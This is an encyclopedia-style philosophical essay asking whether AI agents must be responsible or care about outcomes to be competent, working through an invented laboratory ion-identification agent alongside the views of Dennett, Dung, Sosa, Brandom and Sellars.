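# Do AI systems need to be responsible or to care about outcomes in order to be competent agents?

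## What does it mean to call an AI system a competent agent?

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. Most current agents combine a large language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next) with tools such as a web browser, a code editor or the controls of a laboratory instrument. They write software, search the scientific literature and run experiments, and often succeed.

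Philosophers disagree about whether that success makes AI systems competent agents. Some hold that a real agent must be responsible for what it does. Others hold that it must care how things turn out. The philosopher John Haugeland complained that computers don't give a damn, and *Haugeland's understanding* applies this complaint to language models. Other theories require only the right kind of success. Much of the disagreement arises because "agent", "competent", "responsible" and "care" each have several meanings, and a claim about AI can be obviously true on one meaning and obviously false on another.

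### Two uses of "agent"

Computer scientists have deliberately defined "agent" broadly. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook applies the term to anything that can be viewed as sensing its environment and acting on it, which includes a thermostat. This is the earliest of seven definitions that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compare in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. Later definitions are stricter. One from 2023 requires actions that keep contributing to a goal over a long period, without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance. None of the seven mentions responsibility. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) recounts that Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings distinguished in 1995 between a weak notion of agency (autonomy, responsiveness, initiative, interaction with other agents) and a stronger one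 that adds knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. Commercial usage has become looser. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, found the label on everything from programs that answer a single prompt to customer-support systems that work through many steps.

Philosophers usually start from action. On the account most of them learn first, which goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, an agent is a being that acts for reasons. For example, a woman reaches for a cup because she wants coffee and believes there is some in it. Her desire and belief explain the movement and show why it made sense to her. If she sneezes, the sneeze also has an explanation, but she has no reason for it. Mitchell and colleagues point out that AI systems are not known to have mental states of this kind, and conclude that talk of "agency" in AI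 is questionable. That conclusion depends on defining reasons in terms of such mental states. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) reports that some authors define acting for reasons without appealing to beliefs and desires, so that the definition can cover machines.

People easily slip between the two uses. An engineer calls a program an agent because it reads a mailbox and sends replies. A manager hears "agent" and says that the program decided to refund a customer. The customer hears "decided" and wants to know what it was thinking and whether it is sorry, though nobody has learned anything new about the program. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, a report on a symposium of philosophers and AI researchers in Montreal, describes public and sometimes scientific discourse as moving between these registers in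 this way. To guard against this, *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal proposal about liability, states that by an AI "wanting" something it means only a pattern of behaviour. People also slip in the other direction. A critic observes that a program has no beliefs, infers that it is not an agent, and then infers that it can't do the job. The last step doesn't follow, because the job was defined without reference to beliefs.

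In both uses, an agent is a system that acts, meaning that its behaviour aims at goals and the system itself guides that behaviour. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, give two simple examples. A sponge larva has barely the beginnings of a nervous system, yet it swims towards light, avoids threats and finds a spot on the reef to settle. A robot vacuum cleaner maps a room and starts up when dust builds. Chai and Railton see little reason not to call both of them agents. They contrast them with a grain of sand, which may follow a path through the water similar to the larva's but only goes where the current pushes it. On their view, agency comes in degrees along seven dimensions: representing the world, having goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning, learning, and doing all this without outside control. Accounts of agency differ on what else, if anything, a system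 needs to be an agent in the full sense.

### A laboratory agent

Suppose a laboratory has an AI agent do its routine analysis. The agent must identify which ions (electrically charged atoms or groups of atoms, such as copper or chloride) are in vials of water containing unknown dissolved salts. For each vial, it picks a reagent, has a robot arm add a few drops, checks the colour or the solid that forms, chooses the next test, and eventually records an answer. Over many vials, it is right 90% of the time.

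The example is invented, but the task is real, and 90 is a generous figure. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a simulated version with a limited volume of sample. The best combination of model and software, using models from 2024 and 2025, scored under 60% on the broadest form of the problem. *ChemDeduce* (Cai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight newer models could identify 200 unknown chemicals by running simulated experiments. Their average accuracy ranged from 24% to 67%.

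The imagined agent certainly has reliable success, which means a high rate of reaching the goal over many trials, whatever produces it, but this doesn't establish that it is competent. Competence is a stable disposition to succeed at a kind of task under suitable conditions, as opposed to succeeding by luck. If 90 vials in every 100 happened to contain copper and nothing else, a program that always answered "copper" would match the agent's score while being unable to identify anything. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) argues that one failure doesn't prove that a capacity is missing, any more than one success proves that it is there. It gives the example of a child who fails a psychologist's test of whether she understands other people's false beliefs only because the wording of the question confused her.

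*Just aware enough* (2026) takes up a definition that Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin proposed for machine learning. On this definition, a model has a capability if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries", and would do so by more than coincidence. The word "tries" raises a difficulty, since trying already looks like a modest form of agency. The conditions matter just as much. Google DeepMind tested an agent that works out the structure of molecules from the masses of their fragments. With specialised tools and chemical databases, it was right in 97% of attempts on 100 known compounds, according to the iXBT news report *Google научила ИИ определять молекулы по масс-спектрам с точностью 97%* (2026). Without the tools or the internet, no model got above 4%. So it makes little sense to call the model competent without saying what equipment it has. The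 97% also doesn't apply to compounds that appear in no database. For those, the agent can suggest a formula and a partial analysis, but a chemist has to establish the structure.

The figure of 90 in 100 also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. The laboratory agent might have a one-in-ten chance of error on every vial, in which case it gets five in a row right only about 59% of the time. Or it might handle most mixtures perfectly but fail every time on some, such as those that contain both lead and silver. A laboratory that knew about such a weakness could work around it much more easily than it could work around errors that might occur on any vial.

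Evaluators can look beyond an agent's score to how it reached its answers. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) examined both the answers that people and models gave to abstract puzzles and the rules they stated for them, since a right answer can come with a wrong rule. Ríos-García and colleagues similarly examined the written reasoning of their scientific agents, and found that in 68% of runs the agent gathered a piece of evidence but did not use it. This figure calls for some caution, because a language model did the labelling and written reasoning may be a poor guide to what happens inside a model. Still, a sceptic about the laboratory agent could ask for this kind of evidence in addition to its score of 90.

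### Responsible in which sense?

Suppose the agent reports lead in a vial that has none. Whether it is responsible for the mistake depends on which of three kinds of responsibility we mean. Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argued that a complete theory of moral responsibility needs all three.

An act is attributable to an agent when it expresses the agent's own aims or character. A man who is habitually rude to waiters shows something about himself, whereas a man who knocks over a glass during a seizure doesn't. An agent is answerable for an act when others can properly ask for its reasons and it can revise them. *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (Smith, 2012), a reply to Shoemaker's paper of the same title, contrasts asking a woman to justify her height, which makes no sense, with asking her why she missed a friend's wedding, which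 she can answer and may, in answering, see that her reason was a bad one. An agent is accountable when others can properly blame it, sanction it or make it repair the harm, as when a driver dents a parked car and has to pay for it. According to *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025), accountability requires a forum that can demand information about what the agent did, discuss it with the agent, and impose a penalty. Kun thinks much of today's AI meets none of these three conditions.

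Even a person can be responsible in one sense but not another. Shoemaker describes a mother who goes on caring for her son, a serial killer, although she judges him worthless. She may have no reason to give, but the attachment is deeply hers, so he says it is attributable to her even though she can't answer for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* reports Gary Watson's view that a cruel act can express a person's values even when a brutal upbringing makes it less fair to blame him. Smith argues instead that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility, and she suspects that the mother does have reasons, in the history she shares with her son. She thinks that what Shoemaker calls accountability is just answerability for breaking an obligation to another person.

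With ordinary adults the dispute seldom matters in practice, because the three usually occur together. With the laboratory agent they might not. When asked why it reported lead, the agent will produce a fluent explanation, but it is unclear whether the considerations it gives are the ones that led to the answer, and whether a good objection would change how it treats the next vial. It is also unclear whether the error belongs to the agent or to the company that trained the model. The laboratory can demand a refund from that company or switch the agent off, but whether switching it off could penalize the agent depends on whether anything matters to it.

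### Caring in which sense?

Caring about an outcome means that it matters to you, and it can matter in four ways. The weakest is ranking it above another outcome, as when a diner prefers the soup to the salad but thinks no more about it when the soup has run out. Persisting in pursuit of an outcome takes more. A commuter whose train doesn't come tries the bus, and when the bus is full she walks. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes goals and preferences this way, as internal states that keep a system heading for particular ends even when something disturbs it. The third way is having feelings about the outcome, as when a football supporter is miserable all evening after a defeat that changes nothing else in his life. The fourth is having a stake in it, which means standing to gain or lose by it. A passenger asleep in a car has an enormous stake in whether the driver stays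 awake, though at that moment she feels nothing about it and is doing nothing to bring it about.

In everyday speech, "she cares" tends to mean several of these at once. *Care and vulnerability* (May, 2024) describes care as involving both the importance of a thing to someone and a sense of loss when something threatens it, then asks whether a person could have the first without the second. The question is unavoidable for machines, because engineers know how to build systems that rank and persist. A chess program ranks positions, and the laboratory agent, if it works as described, drops a test that turns out to be ambiguous and tries another. It is a further question whether the agent feels anything when the answer is wrong, or has anything to lose. A philosopher who denies that the agent cares and an engineer who insists that it does may be using the word in different senses, without disagreeing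 about the agent.

### Three claims about what is missing

Suppose that the laboratory agent lacks responsibility, or caring, in one of the more demanding senses. People draw three different conclusions from that.

The conceptual claim is that nothing counts as an agent without responsibility or caring. Success rates have no bearing on it. A clear case of an agent that lacks the supposedly required feature would count against it, and the sponge larva is a candidate if that feature is answerability. Support for it would come from an argument that, without the feature, one can't explain the difference between a system doing something and merely having things happen inside it. The parties risk arguing over a label. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher who spoke at the Montreal symposium, proposed separating minimal, intentional and rational agency, and asking which capacities matter for the question at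 hand instead of whether AI systems are "really" agents.

According to the performance claim, a system without responsibility or caring will fail at some tasks. Trials can test this prediction if its defenders name the tasks beforehand and have a way to tell whether a system cares without inferring it from success. Otherwise they can explain away every success by saying that the system must have cared. If a system that plainly lacked responsibility or caring did a named task well, that would be evidence against the claim. Persistent failure would support it, but only if the lack of responsibility or caring explained the failure better than more ordinary causes, such as poor tools or too little training. The laboratory agent's ten errors in a hundred aren't evidence either way until someone finds out what caused them.

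The trust claim is that people should not rely on a system without responsibility or caring, however well it performs. This is partly a claim about values, so trials alone won't settle it. It is supported by cases where a good record gave no warning of a disaster and an agent with something at stake would have stopped to check. But people rely every day on bridges and thermometers, which bear no responsibility themselves, because inspectors and manufacturers are responsible for them.

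Facal reports that the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argues that present language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions and so are not agents in any meaningful sense, and that treating them as agents leads to misplaced trust. She may be right on both points, but the first doesn't establish the second, because something without beliefs, such as a thermometer, can deserve trust, and many people are untrustworthy despite having beliefs.

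### "Not yet" and "never"

Each of the three claims is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that current systems lack something or that no machine could have it. The first reading depends on evidence about particular machines at a particular date, and a new design can overturn it. The second requires an argument from what machines are, since no survey of existing products could establish it.

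Speakers at the Montreal symposium disagreed about what makes something an agent. Xabier Barandiaran held that a genuine agent maintains itself and that outcomes matter to it, and that living organisms meet these conditions in ways that current AI systems do not. As stated, his view leaves room for a future machine that maintains itself. Marion Korosec-Serfaty drew on Aristotle's distinction between natural things, whose purposes come from within, and artefacts, whose purposes come from their makers. If being an artefact is itself the obstacle, better engineering won't remove it. Chai and Railton would object that, although people set most of the goals of today's AI systems, nothing in the idea of agency requires this to continue.

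Some researchers are trying to engineer even feeling, which looks like the hardest thing to build. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) argues that feeling consists in a certain way of registering and prioritising one's own needs, so it should be possible to construct a system that feels. Its research team has spent several years developing an artificial agent on those principles. Their theory of feeling is far from settled. Refuting it would show only that this design fails, and someone who accepts it can still deny that the laboratory agent, which has no such design, feels anything about lead.

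## Is reliable success enough to make a system a competent agent?

Several philosophers think that a system that scores well is a competent agent if its behaviour also shows the right pattern and its successes come from its own abilities. If they are right, the laboratory agent could be a competent agent even if it had no feelings, nobody could hold it responsible and no result mattered to it.

### Predicting a system by its goals

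The best-known theory of this kind began with Dennett's (1971) *Intentional Systems*, in which he asked how someone playing chess against a computer might predict its next move. In principle, she could calculate it from the state of the circuits and the laws of physics, which Dennett called the physical stance, but this would take hopelessly long. She could take the design stance and follow the program's instructions step by step, but by 1971 the best programs were too complex for even their designers to do this. The practical method is to assume that the computer has certain information and certain goals, such as winning pieces and giving checkmate, and to expect the most sensible move given both. Dennett called this the intentional stance, and anything whose behaviour it explains and predicts an intentional system.

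People often predict what an animal will do from what it perceives and wants. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we know which way it will go without knowing anything about its nerves. A chemist could do the same with the laboratory agent. Suppose it adds chloride to a vial and a white solid forms, which could mean silver or lead. The chemist can expect it to add ammonia next, because ammonia dissolves the silver compound but not the lead compound. She needs to know some chemistry and what the agent is trying to find out, but nothing about its program.

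Dennett thought it a mistake to worry about whether the computer *really* has beliefs and desires, since the predictions are the same whatever we call them. He added that attributing beliefs and desires to the computer works as a way to predict its behavior whether or not it is conscious or a moral agent. He claimed little more than this for the machine, and described its rationality as "pinched and artificial".

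Dennett's paper defines intentional systems, and Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, goes further by defining agency. On Ward's account, an AI system has agency to the extent that describing it in terms of beliefs and goals is useful. Ward treats this as essentially the same as the system adapting robustly, across a range of general environments, to achieve coherent goals. The two criteria don't obviously coincide. Dennett's chess computer easily meets the first, but it operates only in chess. Language models have the opposite problem, as Ward notes, because they work in many environments but may change their behaviour in response to irrelevant features of a prompt.

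A common complaint about the intentional stance is that it applies to too many things. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett applies it to a thermostat: the thermostat closed the switch because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted it to be at 65, and thought that closing the switch would warm it. This explanation predicts the thermostat's behaviour well, but so does knowing how the switch works. Bennett contrasts the thermostat with an animal that seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different cues. A purely physiological description would miss what all these movements have in common, which is that the animal is looking for food. By that test, talk of wanting adds nothing to a description of the thermostat, but it adds a good deal to a description of the laboratory agent, which can test for lead with chloride, iodide or sulphate, three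 procedures united by the aim of finding lead.

### Five dimensions

Dennett also held that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone who is trying to predict it. This is awkward for a theory of agency, because a chess computer shouldn't stop being an agent when a cleverer engineer can predict it from its code. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, keeps Dennett's idea but treats goals as objective patterns in behaviour, which exist whether or not anyone uses them to make predictions. A system has a goal in this minimal sense if it aims for some state in many kinds of situation and maintains that state against disturbance. A bacterium that avoids noxious chemicals has a goal, but a pocket calculator doesn't, because it doesn't seek out or maintain any state.

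For Dung, this is only the lowest level of *goal-directedness*, one of five dimensions of agency. At a higher level, a system works out what outcomes its possible actions would have and how valuable each would be, instead of repeating whatever has worked before. *Autonomy* means acting without someone else's prompting and, at a higher level, relying more on what the system has learned than on what its designer put in. *Efficacy* means affecting the world without going through another being. *Planning* means making decisions that depend on one another over time, and having learned to respond to what is useful as a step towards something else. *Intentionality* means acting for reasons, and Dung proposes that a system can do this if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and then endorse or revise them. None of the five dimensions presupposes consciousness.

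Applied to a thermostat, a chess program and the laboratory agent, these criteria give roughly the following profiles.

| Dimension | Thermostat | Chess program | Laboratory agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal: keeps a room at one temperature | High within chess: compares the positions its moves would lead to | Present: switches tests to reach an answer, though how it weighs outcomes is unclear |
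| Autonomy | Runs without prompting but learns nothing | Waits for someone to start a game; some designs learn | Waits for a task, then runs through many steps; relies heavily on learning |
| Efficacy | High: warms a real room by itself | Low: acts only on a virtual board | Considerable: handles real liquids, with people supervising |
| Planning | None | Looks many moves ahead, which counts only if it learned to | Present: chooses tests with later tests in mind |
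| Intentionality | None | None | Disputed: can state and revise reasons, which may not be the ones that drive it |

A chatbot without tools would do much worse than the laboratory agent on efficacy, because it only produces text and a person has to act on it. A thermostat beats a chess program on this dimension because efficacy concerns a system's ability to act on its surroundings, not its intelligence. Dung holds that one system has more agency than another overall only if it is at least equal on every dimension and ahead on some. On this view, neither the thermostat nor the chess program is more of an agent than the other, since each is ahead on some dimension.

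### Do degrees rule out a threshold?

If agency comes in degrees along several dimensions, anyone who makes responsibility a condition of being an agent at all has to explain why that particular feature is required. What Dung calls intentionality comes close to answerability, since it involves reflecting on reasons and revising them. But a system that lacks it entirely is still an agent, with agency along fewer dimensions. Dung similarly counts people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, as agents even though they have very little efficacy.

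Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, argue against all-or-nothing requirements for agency. Their targets include Kenneth Himma, who holds that an agent has to be conscious, and Philip Brey, who ties action to rational thought and self-interested judgment. They point out that such definitions don't easily account for dolphins, infants, or a chimpanzee that grabs a toy because it wants to play. They also argue that the definitions get in the way after a self-driving car crashes, because investigators need to know which decisions the software made before they can divide the blame between the driver and the developer. Even ordinary anti-lock brakes adjust the pressure on each wheel faster than any driver consciously could, so we can't blame the driver for the individual adjustments. A car might also be excellent on a motorway but bad at judging how far onto a pavement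 it may go to let an ambulance past, which local drivers in Lisbon would know.

The infants and the chimpanzee are a better argument against a threshold than the car crash. An investigator can read in the car's log what the software did and when without calling the software an agent, so the crash doesn't force anyone to give up a threshold. It is much harder to deny that a one-year-old reaching for a toy is doing something. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a forum summary of Dennett's later work, proposes replacing the question of whether AI systems will or won't "be agents" with a question of degree.

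A defender of a threshold can reply that something can come in degrees and still have a threshold, just as water warms gradually but boils at a definite point. Dung himself keeps one threshold, because he holds that nothing is an agent without minimal goal-directedness. A robot that picks its movements at random might start moving and knock things over without any help, but its independence would serve no purpose. He suggests that real independence requires having goals of one's own.

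The defender can also use this argument, by asking in what sense the laboratory agent's goal of identifying ions is its own when a company gave it that goal. On Dung's definition, it is enough that the agent's behaviour shows the pattern. The defender will say that a goal becomes one's own only when one cares about it or takes responsibility for pursuing it. This is a serious reply, and listing more dimensions won't answer it. But infants don't take responsibility for their goals either. The defender can try to resolve this difficulty by separating goal-directed behaviour from agency in the full sense, much as the philosopher Robert Brandom separates responding reliably to red things from committing oneself to the claim that something is red. The distinction may be a good one, but the defender still has to argue that only the fuller kind counts as agency.

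Symons and Abumusab allow that moral responsibility may be a yes-or-no matter even if agency comes in degrees. So treating agency as a matter of degree puts the burden of proof on those who claim there is a threshold, but it doesn't rule out every threshold.

### Success because of skill

The most influential account of competence comes from the study of knowledge. In *Knowing full well*, Sosa (2008) gives the example of an archer whose shot is accurate if it hits the target and adroit if it shows skill. If she shoots skilfully, but one gust of wind blows the arrow off course and another blows it back to the bull's-eye, the shot is both accurate and adroit, but it hits because of the wind. Sosa calls a shot apt only if it succeeds *because of* the archer's skill.

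Sosa applies this to anything that has an aim, including tennis serves and beliefs. The aim doesn't have to be a good one, so a murderer's shot can be excellent as a shot. But the murderer is a responsible person who cares a great deal about hitting his victim, so Sosa's other examples are more relevant to AI. He says thermostats, hearts and bridges can all perform well, and none of them cares about anything. But he also says it would be a stretch to call a puppet an agent, however smoothly its limbs move. People have reasons that motivate them, whereas a thermostat has an aim without being motivated by it. Sosa's analysis therefore allows good performance without responsibility or caring, but it doesn't make every good performer an agent. To show that a good performer is an agent, we would also need an account like Dung's.

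Full competence also requires the right conditions for using a skill. Greco, reviewing Sosa's 2021 book *Epistemic Explanations*, explains that it combines skill, shape and situation. A good driver still has the skill when she is asleep, but she isn't in shape to use it, and on an icy road she isn't in the right situation. Without its tools and databases, Google DeepMind's molecule-identifying agent lacks part of the situation it needs.

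Sosa adds a higher grade, in which the performer also judges well whether to try. Unlike an archer in a competition, who has to shoot when her turn comes, a hunter can wait. Suppose a hunter named Diana has been drinking and shoots in a storm. The wind happens to drop, and she is still just sober enough for her skill to bring the arrow to the target. The shot is apt, but taking it was foolish. Sosa would call the shot fully apt if she had taken it because she correctly judged the risk acceptable, and if her success had come partly from that judgment. Some critics who deny that AI systems can make discoveries appeal to this higher grade.

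The laboratory agent would show something of the kind if it reported "undetermined" whenever too little of a sample remained for a reliable test. This need not involve caring about the outcome. The agent has to estimate how likely it is to be right, but the laboratory can weigh how bad failure would be and decide how likely is likely enough, for example by telling the agent to answer only when it is at least 95% sure. A critic could fairly say that part of the good judgment then belongs to the laboratory, but ordinary competence on Sosa's account requires only aptness. *Hoops and Barns* (Kelp, Boult and colleagues, 2017), among others, disputes his claim that full aptness is what makes a performance fully desirable.

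### Two systems with the same score

Suppose a laboratory tests two systems by having each identify the ions in 100 vials, and both get 90 right. One system, Tracker, adds reagents and bases its answers on the colours and solids that form. The other, Rote, has learned that the technician always loads the rack in the same order, with twenty vials of copper first, then twenty of lead, and so on through five ions. Rote also runs tests, but it answers by each vial's position. It gets ten wrong because the technician put those vials in the wrong places.

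Then someone shuffles the rack. Tracker scores 88 and Rote scores 20, the score expected from guessing among five equally common ions. Tracker's two-point drop means little, since chance alone often moves a score like that by about three points on 100 vials, but chance can't plausibly explain Rote's seventy-point drop.

So two systems can have the same success rate even though only one of them can identify ions. In Sosa's terms, Rote's 90 correct answers were accurate but not apt, because no skill at chemical analysis produced them. Kasirzadeh and McGeer's *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems* distinguishes the strength of a disposition, which is how likely it is to show itself in the right conditions, from its robustness, which is the range of conditions in which it does so. A dog that always sits for its master but ignores everyone else has a strong disposition that is not robust.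 Rote's disposition to answer correctly is also strong but not robust, because it depends on nobody touching the rack.

Every competence needs suitable conditions, but the order of an unshuffled rack gives Rote the answer itself. Greco reports Sosa's example of a fielder who makes a fine catch under floodlights that could have failed at any moment. She still gets full credit, because the lights only let her see the ball and she has to do the catching. Rote's reliance on the order shows when the technician leaves it alone but changes the chemistry. If lead goes where copper normally does, Tracker's answer changes to lead and Rote's stays the same.

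These checks suggest how to revise the idea that success is enough. A system is competent at identifying ions if it *would* succeed across the relevant variations, with the same ions in a different order and different ions in the same places, not merely if it has succeeded so far. Philosophers call this counterfactual success because it concerns situations that may never arise. This standard doesn't require the system to care about the answer, have anything to lose, or be able to take the blame.

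The difference might take a long time to show up in ordinary use. If one rack in ten arrived shuffled, Rote would average 83 and Tracker almost 90. A busy supervisor might attribute the gap to a bad batch of reagent.

A defender of the performance claim could argue that Rote took the shortcut because nobody varied the order of the rack during training. Shuffling the rack then would probably have removed the shortcut without giving the system anything to care about. Perhaps a system that cared about chemistry would have learned some, but students who care desperately about passing an exam also memorise the order of the questions if they can get it.

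Shuffling tests only one kind of variation. Tracker might still fail on cloudy water or on mixtures of lead and silver. No system succeeds in all conditions, so evaluators have to choose which conditions matter. Kasirzadeh and McGeer accept that our purposes guide this choice. For example, we may well describe a dog that obeys only its master as well trained, because only its master has to manage it.

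### Skill, habit or something else?

Kasirzadeh and McGeer mainly ask what kind of ability an AI system has. They start from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who in 1949 distinguished several sorts of disposition. Some are not learned, such as the fragility of glass. A dog learns to sit on command, but it does much the same thing every time, so Ryle would call this a habit. A mountaineer has a skill, because she adjusts to each new rock face and improves as she climbs. Ryle wrote of someone like her that "the agent is still learning".

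On this scheme, a chess program that follows fixed rules resembles the glass. If an opponent finds a way to beat it, the same moves will work again. Systems that use reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error from rewards, have to practise. The simpler ones seem to have habits, and the more advanced ones have something closer to skills. But all of them differ from people in ways that don't fit Ryle's categories. Engineers can copy a trained system's abilities to another machine. Its abilities don't fade with disuse, and it doesn't get tired or distracted, but it may fail after a small change that no person would notice. Kasirzadeh and McGeer conclude that such systems have a third, "blended" kind of ability.

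Many language-model agents probably belong in this third group, since developers often train the underlying models partly by reinforcement. These agents can adjust to surprises within a task. But if the model stays fixed between tasks, the laboratory agent will handle the hundredth vial without having learned anything from the earlier ones, unless it has kept notes.

This account at most partly supports the view that competence needs no responsibility. Kasirzadeh and McGeer hold that skilled people see features of a situation as reasons, learn from criticism, and can explain what they are doing, which makes them answerable. They leave open whether AI systems can do these things, but suspect that a system could not match human adaptability without them. They say that any system that could do them would be responsible in a basic sense, though not yet a moral one.

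Responsibility of this kind would come with a high degree of skill, so a system could be competent at some tasks without it. Ryle classes tying shoelaces as a habit, and a child who can do it reliably is competent at it. Identifying five familiar ions may be similar. Open-ended work might well need more, and for such work Kasirzadeh and McGeer's suspicion amounts to a version of the performance claim. One could test it by seeing whether systems that can't learn from criticism fall behind as tasks become less familiar.

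### Is agency a property of a system at all?

Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, disagree with all these accounts. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that agency is something people attribute to one another, and to some other things, in the course of social life, rather than something a system has to any degree. They also argue that agency is inseparable from accountability: who may praise or blame whom, who is entitled to act, and who has obligations. They criticise Symons and Abumusab for treating agency as something an individual "has", even if it comes in many kinds and degrees.

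Researchers who compared six definitions of an agent from 1990s AI research found that only Cristiano Castelfranchi's included any element of accountability. They also cite an experiment in which some participants saw a chatbot as an agent and others did not. Part of their worry is political, because a company that convinces the public that its software acts by itself may find it easier to avoid blame when the software does harm.

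We can test the objection by changing how people treat the systems and leaving everything else alone. If the laboratory's staff came to regard Rote as a colleague, thanking it, telling it off and putting its name on the rota, it would still score about 20 the next time someone shuffled the rack. Tracker would still score about 88 if they treated it as a piece of glassware. Timaite and Castelle mention that California has both granted and revoked permission for driverless cars. Revoking it changed what the operators were allowed to do, but not how well the cars braked. Competence, at least, does not depend on attribution in this way.

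They could reply, correctly, that people decide what counts as a right answer and which conditions matter. But that doesn't make the result a matter of social attribution. Examiners choose the manoeuvres in a driving test, but they don't decide whether the learner hits the kerb.

The objection is harder to assess when it concerns agency, because Timaite and Castelle may be using the word for a status that only a community can confer. If so, no experiment on Tracker alone could show whether it has that status. But their evidence doesn't show that this is the only thing worth calling agency. When two people disagree about whether a chatbot is an agent, its status may vary with the observer, or one of them may be wrong. Dung takes the second possibility seriously, and sets aside research on when people see AI systems as having minds because superficial features, such as physical appearance,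 strongly influence their judgments.

Timaite and Castelle's strongest point is about accountability. We can't infer from a score of 88 on a shuffled rack whether it makes sense to blame Tracker for a mistake, or who should pay for one, because that depends on arrangements between people. But someone can accept this and still rely on Tracker to handle the next rack of vials.

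## Must an agent be responsible for what it does?

Tracker identifies ions by their chemistry, and would do so even if no one could blame it for a mistake. Someone who accepts this can still deny that Tracker ever *judges* that a vial contains lead. The best-developed reason for denying it comes from a line of thought that began with the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. On this view, to judge something is to take on a commitment that other people can ask you to justify. An agent must therefore be answerable for its judgments in order to make them, and if acting for a reason involves judging, it must be answerable in order to act for a reason too.

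### What the parrot lacks

Brandom, in *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, compares a person who reports that a ball is red with a parrot that has learned to say "That's red" when it sees red things, and with a thermostat that turns on the furnace when the temperature drops to 60 degrees. All three respond reliably to their surroundings, and so does a lump of iron, which rusts in some surroundings and not in others. If responding reliably were enough for judgment, the rusting iron would be judging that the air was damp. So the first premise, that judgment takes more than a reliable response, seems correct.

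The second premise concerns what more it takes. The parrot may be as awake as its owner. In a commentary on Sellars, Brandom attributes the difference between them to sapience, or understanding, which even a sentient animal may lack. The parrot doesn't have the concept of red. Having that concept means knowing, in practice, what follows from the claim that something is red and what that claim follows from. The owner can infer that a scarlet ball is red, that a red ball is coloured, and that it isn't green, but the parrot infers none of this. Nobody can therefore have just one concept, since having any concept means connecting it with others.

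The third premise is about responsibility. In *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, Brandom (2018) says that a speaker who makes a claim commits herself, and that others can always question whether she is entitled to the commitment. Suppose a chemist writes "lead" beside vial 12. This commits her to the water being unfit to drink, whether or not she thought of that. If a colleague points out that the white solid dissolved in ammonia, which suggests silver, she has to explain the result or withdraw the claim. Someone who wrote "lead" and saw no need to do either wouldn't be making a claim.

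In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Sellars had set a further condition. He held that a person who says "This is green" expresses knowledge only if she knows that her saying so is a reliable sign of green things in decent light. On the "thermometer view", which he was arguing against, it is enough that she tends to say it when, and only when, she is looking at something green in standard conditions. Sellars agreed that such a report has a kind of authority, because others can infer from it that something green is there, but he held that the speaker must also recognise this authority.

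This seems to lead to a regress. To know that her reports are reliable, she needs earlier observations as evidence, but those would count as knowledge only if she already knew that her reports were reliable. Sellars replied that the earlier observations need not have been knowledge when she made them. A child first acquires the habit of saying "green" at the right moments. Once she has learned what makes such remarks reliable, she can remember those moments and use them as evidence. When we then call her state knowledge, we place it in what Sellars called "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say.

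The last step extends the argument from judgment to action. A man who takes an umbrella because it is raining regards the rain as a reason to take it, and that is a judgment. So if judging requires answerability, acting for reasons does too. Anyone who also defines an agent as a being that acts for reasons arrives at the conceptual claim.

### The laboratory agent as a maker of claims

The laboratory agent does better on these tests than the parrot. It can work out that a solid dissolving in ammonia suggests silver, and that a vial containing only silver contains no lead. It is less clear whether these inferences guide its actions, since the agents that Ríos-García and colleagues tested often ignored their own evidence. But that is a problem with how well the inferences work, which engineers can improve.

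Sellars's condition on observers may bear on performance, because a system that doesn't know when to discount its own reports will make avoidable mistakes. Lead iodide, for example, is bright yellow, but a white solid also looks yellow under a yellow lamp. A chemist who knows that her colour reports are reliable only in ordinary light will change the lamp before she writes anything down, while an agent that merely responds to yellow will report lead. However, a developer could supply the missing knowledge with a light meter and a rule, and it seems odd to suppose that this would make the agent responsible for anything.

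Commitment is harder to supply. An agent that withdrew its answer whenever the laboratory objected wouldn't be taking responsibility for any of its answers. It would have to keep an answer when the objection was bad, withdraw it when the objection was good, and then correct whatever else it had inferred from the mistake. Even if it did all this, someone could say that it was only behaving as a committed person would. Brandom treats the matter as open, since he lists the prospects for understanding in non-living, non-sentient computers among the questions his approach should illuminate.

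Suppose the sceptic is right and the laboratory agent makes no claims. Its printed "lead" would then be like a thermometer reading, which means something only to the person who reads it. The argument would establish what kind of thing the printout is, but would give us no reason to expect it to be wrong.

### Frankfurt's spider

The umbrella example depends on the assumption that acting means acting for reasons. In 1978 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected to defining action too narrowly, using the example of a spider. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a spider walking across a table directly controls its leg movements, and those movements have a purpose for the spider. If a child ties strings to the legs and pulls, the legs may move in the same way, but the spider isn't walking.

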